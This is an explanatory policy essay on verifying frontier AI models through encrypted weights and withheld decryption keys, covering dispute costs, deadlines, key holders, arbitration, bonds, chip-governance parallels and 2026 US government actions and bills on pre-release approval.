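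A second evaluator helps when the first may have made a systematic error, but it should use different hardware and software so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake. The MIRI design includes this safeguard by requiring its three systems to agree. With key withholding, however, that rule would let either side block the verdict by making its own system disagree. Deliberate disagreements can also leak a secret, one yes-or-no answer at a time, so the paper suggests setting a limit on the number of faults and treating any excess as suspicious in itself. Instead of requiring all three systems to agree, the parties could accept the verdict of two, but then each would have to trust the third party not to side with its rival.

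If the cause is still unclear, inspectors can visit the data centre. They can compare serial numbers with the register, look for opened enclosures and interview the engineers who ran the job. Nuclear inspectors similarly re-count all the material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues would also permit more intrusive checks at this stage. The test programs could release more than a pass or a fail, although even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. People could read the developer's declarations, starting with its own employees, who would know if something was false. The verifier would read the code only as a last resort, because that gives up confidentiality altogether.

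Their emergency measure is to switch off some or all of the developer's computing clusters during the investigation. Key withholding makes this less necessary because the developer already can't use the disputed model. A shutdown would still make sense if the verifier suspected that the developer was training another model on unlocked chips.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for violations that remain unproven, so that a developer can't build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. The verifier could apply this idea to a decryption key by releasing the key only into approved devices, on a short licence, and continuing to investigate while the developer used the model. This would suit a disputed record better than a suspected dangerous ability, because a dangerous model could do harm on approved devices too. Some mismatches may never be explained, so the agreement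 has to specify in advance whether the developer gets the key in those cases.

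## What happens when a costly model stays locked

During a dispute over a failed check, the developer can't use its model, and competitors keep releasing better ones. How much the developer loses by waiting determines how long the verifier can reasonably take and what should happen if it has no answer by then.

### What a delay costs

Take an invented model that costs $500 million to train and is worth $720 million to the developer on the day training ends. If the value of access then shrinks by the same proportion every day, after a delay of $d$ days it is

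$$V(d) = 720\,e^{-d/180}$$

in millions of dollars. At this rate the model loses half its value in about 125 days.

| Delay in days | Remaining value ($ million) | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 693 | 27 |
| 30 | 609 | 111 |
| 66 | 499 | 221 |
| 90 | 437 | 283 |
| 180 | 265 | 455 |

After about 66 days, the model's remaining value drops below its training cost. The developer will still want the key, because unlocking the model is worth $499 million. But a developer that expected such a delay would have had no reason to train the model.

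These figures depend heavily on how fast competitors catch up. If the 180 in the formula were 90, a 30-day delay would cost $204 million, and the remaining value would fall below the training cost after 33 days. If it were 360, the delay would cost $58 million, and the value would stay above the training cost for 131 days. For a state that wants a model for defence, the value may not decline smoothly, since the state might need the model during one particular crisis.

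Settling disputes quickly also makes the lock a better deterrent. In the earlier calculation of incentives, the developer lost the whole model after a false alarm, and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent raised the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 15 to 19 per cent. If honest developers get their key after 30 days and violators never do, the required rate falls back to about 15 per cent.

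### If the deadline passes without an answer

An encrypted model stays locked if nobody acts. A contract could promise release on day 60, but a verifier that holds the key could break that promise. The parties could instead put the verifier's share of the key in a protected device that releases it on day 60 unless the verifier sends a signed objection. The device would need to be at a neutral site, with several ways for an objection to reach it, because a developer that housed the device could block objections by disconnecting it from the network. No published design appears to include such a device.

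| If time runs out | Whom it favours | How the developer could exploit it | How the verifier could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is released | The developer | Answer questions slowly until the deadline | Report a doubtful violation just in time |
| The model stays locked | The verifier | Abandon a model that broke the rules without admitting anything | Do nothing, at little cost to itself |
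| The developer gets restricted use | The developer, if restricted use is worth nearly as much as full use | Use the model for its own AI research and stop cooperating | Leave the restrictions in place for years |
| An arbitrator decides | Whichever side has the better evidence or more influence over the arbitrator | Save documents for the hearing | Pass on every difficult case to avoid blame |

The parties could reduce stalling by counting each day of delay against the party that caused it. With a 45-day limit, a developer that took 12 days to supply a checkpoint would extend the deadline to day 57, but a verifier that took 12 days to read it would get no extra time. Signed, dated requests and replies would show who was late. The verifier could still ask for an impossible number of files, so the agreement would also need to limit how many it can request.

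The right default also depends on how much harm the model could do. Let $p$ be the chance that the model broke the rule, and $H$ the expected harm, in millions of dollars, if it did and the developer got it 90 days early. A neutral party that weighed both sides' losses equally would keep the model locked for those 90 days if

$$p\,H > (1-p) \times 283$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 models, a model that failed one check had about a 45 per cent chance of having broken the rule. Keeping it locked would then be worthwhile if the expected harm was more than about $340 million. This threshold would rise to $1.6 billion if the model passed an independent repeat test and fall to $21 million if it failed again. The harm from a missing file of licensed news articles would rarely reach these amounts. The expected harm from a model that might help someone start a pandemic would exceed all of them,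 so that model should stay locked even when a violation is unlikely.

### A key holder who is silent, careless or hostile

A model can also stay locked after it has passed every check, because a key holder does not release its share. If the holder is merely slow, having a spare holder solves most of the problem. Suppose each of three holders has a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach in a given week. The chance of a delay is 14 per cent if all three must act, but 0.7 per cent if any two are enough. The agreement could also name deputies, whose shares would count if a holder had not responded after, say, five working days.

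A lost key is worse because no arbitrator can order its return. The developer could train the model again from its records, but if that took 54 days, as Meta's run did, access would be worth only $533 million by the end, barely enough to cover another $500 million of training. If the parties discovered the loss 30 days into a dispute, retraining would cost more than access would be worth by the time it finished.

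The guarantee processors already have to keep the checkpoint keys until the checks are over. If they kept the key to the last checkpoint until the developer had opened the finished model, a lost key might set the developer back by only the last hour of training. But the key to a nearly finished model would then stay in the developer's building for longer. The guarantee processor could also fail. Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that concentrating enforcement in one such processor creates a single point of failure. If someone found a serious flaw in its software, the verifier might have to stop releasing keys for every model at once.

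The hardest case is a key holder who has seen the results and refuses to release the key for political reasons. A government might block a rival's model over a trade dispute, or because the model is good. Replacing the holder with a deputy from the same government would not help.

### What carries over from rules for chips

States that shared control over AI chips would face similar vetoes, and Aarne and Petrie have worked out how states might handle them. In their basic scheme, major states or groups of states act as approvers, and a FlexHEG device accepts new rules only if all the approvers sign them. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, measured by the device's own clock. If no new rules have arrived by then, the device locks down. If the approvers disagree, a majority of them can extend the current rules.

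An approver that vetoes a stricter chip rule keeps the old, looser one in force, provided the others extend it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the most risk-tolerant approver to determine how strict the rules are. Vetoing the release of a model's key has the opposite effect, because it keeps the model locked and so lets the most cautious or most hostile holder decide. Adding approvers makes it harder both to tighten the chip rules and to unlock a model.

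Extensions don't help with a first release because there is no earlier permission to extend. They could help later if the developer ran the model on approved devices under a 30-day licence. A majority of the holders could then renew the licence during a dispute, so a single government couldn't switch off a model that hospitals relied on.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a way to abuse extensions. All the approvers agree to stricter rules, but one also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and keeps using them in some of its data centres. One remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature in sequence and blocks conflicting permissions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research. The same device would suit approvals for decrypting models, because if approvals 41 and 43 were on record but 42 was missing, the approver would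 have to explain the gap. It would not expose holders who secretly combined their key shares, since doing so would leave no gap in the record.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a baseline ruleset, which a device would return to when its current rules expired, instead of locking down. The baseline would always permit computation on a small enough scale, and they compare it to a bill of rights. The equivalent for a model would be a minimum level of use that no holder could veto, such as a fixed number of answers a day on approved devices, with no further training. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early FlexHEG devices. It might be easier for a single model, since existing key services can tie a key to one approved program.

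The comparison is flawed, though, because small computations are fairly safe due to their size, while a single answer from a dangerous model could be enough to help someone make a weapon. It may be better to guarantee the developer continued use of its previous model, which has already passed verification, so that a veto would deny it only the improvement from the new one. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that states might accept vetoes over AI research more easily if the chips that run existing systems kept working.

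They also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. They think this is often unreasonable for chips, because new evidence of danger may justify new restrictions. A ratchet makes more sense for a single model, where the parties could agree before training that they may later waive a condition but not add one. The verifier would then need a separate emergency power for unforeseen dangers.

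### Remedies for a wrongful delay

Published plans for locking models don't appear to cover compensation, bonds or arbitration, so how these would work is largely an inference.

**Restricted use** reduces the developer's loss during a dispute. If the developer could earn 60 per cent of its usual income from the model on approved devices, a 90-day dispute would cost it $113 million instead of $283 million. Restricted use is a poor remedy when the rule is meant to stop the developer from using the model in its own AI research, because that work can continue on approved devices.

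Compensating developers for false alarms could be expensive for a regulator. The checks on 1,000 models in the earlier example raised about 48 false alarms. If those models were worth $720 million each and stayed locked for 30 days, the losses would come to $5.3 billion. A regulator that had to pay this from its own budget might become afraid to fail anyone. If all 1,000 developers shared the losses, however, each would pay $5.3 million, or about 0.7 per cent of the value of access. They could pay this into an insurance fund before training.

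A developer would have an incentive to exaggerate its model's value. The fund could ask for a valuation before training and charge a percentage of it, so doubling the valuation would double the fee as well as the possible payout. The fund might cover only 80 per cent of the loss, and nothing for days the developer wasted, because a fully insured developer would have little reason to hurry.

Bonds may work better between states, which can't sue each other for damages as easily. Each state would deposit money with a neutral bank and lose it if an arbitrator found that it had withheld a key without good reason. The bond has to exceed the verifier's gain from the delay, which may be larger than the developer's loss. If holding back a rival's model for 90 days were worth $400 million to a state, a $283 million bond wouldn't deter it.

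A developer could also post a bond to get its key early. In the earlier example, breaking the rule brought in $100 million and saved $20 million in compliance costs. If later checks had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the violation, the bond would have to be at least $240 million to offset that $120 million gain. The verifier could keep the money but couldn't retrieve weights that the developer had copied, so a bond would suit only rules for which money is an adequate remedy.

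An **arbitrator** needs power over the key as well as good judgment. A hostile verifier can ignore an arbitrator who can only issue an opinion, so the arbitrator should hold a key share that can unlock the model when combined with the developer's. A 30-day hearing costs $111 million, so the parties could choose the arbitrators before training starts and let them permit restricted use within the first week. The United States and China might struggle to find anyone both regard as neutral, but each could choose one arbitrator and let those two choose a third, as states have often done in other disputes.

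An emergency override could either unlock a model or keep it locked. For example, if a cyberattack were under way and the locked model were the best tool for finding the flaw being exploited, one official might be allowed to release the key to approved devices for a week. The permission would lapse unless the other key holders confirmed it. Allowing this only once per model would discourage officials from inventing emergencies.

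The opposite override stops a model already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The developer would still operate the switch. Under key withholding, the verifier could stop the model by refusing to renew its licence, but only if the developer had never received a readable copy.

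### The June 2026 withdrawal

The United States has already interrupted access to two expensive models, though without encryption. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market on 12 June 2026. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls and that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

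The interruption lasted 19 days. A delay that long would cost the developer in the invented example about $72 million, though Anthropic's losses may have been very different. Because nobody withheld a key, Anthropic still had readable weights and could in principle study and repair the models, but the government had to rely on the company to obey.

The order, which gave Anthropic no due process, shows what can go wrong when a government can block a model but has no agreed procedure for doing so. The legal research group LawAI takes no position on whether the decision was justified, but criticises the government for improvising with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have been lawful.

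Even the motive for the order is disputed. LawAI refers to a vulnerability whose seriousness people disagree about. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* instead presents the order as probably a continuation of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Outsiders would have the same trouble judging why a key holder refused to release a key. An agreement could require the holder to name the failed check in a signed statement, so that an arbitrator could examine it.

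Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first supply GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This limited who could buy access, but OpenAI kept the weights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409, which the administration issued in June, expands voluntary oversight but does not require a license or clearance before release. Conner, however, calls the result a de facto licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

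Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the test questions classified but publish the computing or capability threshold that triggers a review. A verifier that withholds decryption keys could do the same. Before spending $500 million, a developer needs to know whether the verifier will lock its model, but it doesn't need to see the test questions.

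### Proposals for approval before release

Congress is considering giving the government more formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until a regulator approved it. Independent organisations would test the models. Senator Adam Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

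The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promise due process.

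The third bill, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is closer to key withholding because it requires tests before internal use, the stage at which a developer can already put a model to work on its own research. But neither it nor the MONITOR Act would encrypt the weights, so a developer could still break the law and face penalties afterwards. Delay also weakens the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months. By the formula above, a model finished on the day the bill passed would have lost 95 per cent of its value by then.

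Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would make release the default. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The limit also looks high beside the invented example, in which one failed check justified keeping the model locked for another 90 days if the expected harm was above $340 million. A court might reasonably ask for more evidence than one failed check before stopping a company from selling its product, but the draft would require the same size of threat however strong the evidence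 was.

American constitutional law may limit how long a verifier could keep a model locked. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, the court had to decide promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. If the same rules applied to model weights, a regulator couldn't keep a model locked just by failing to reach a decision.
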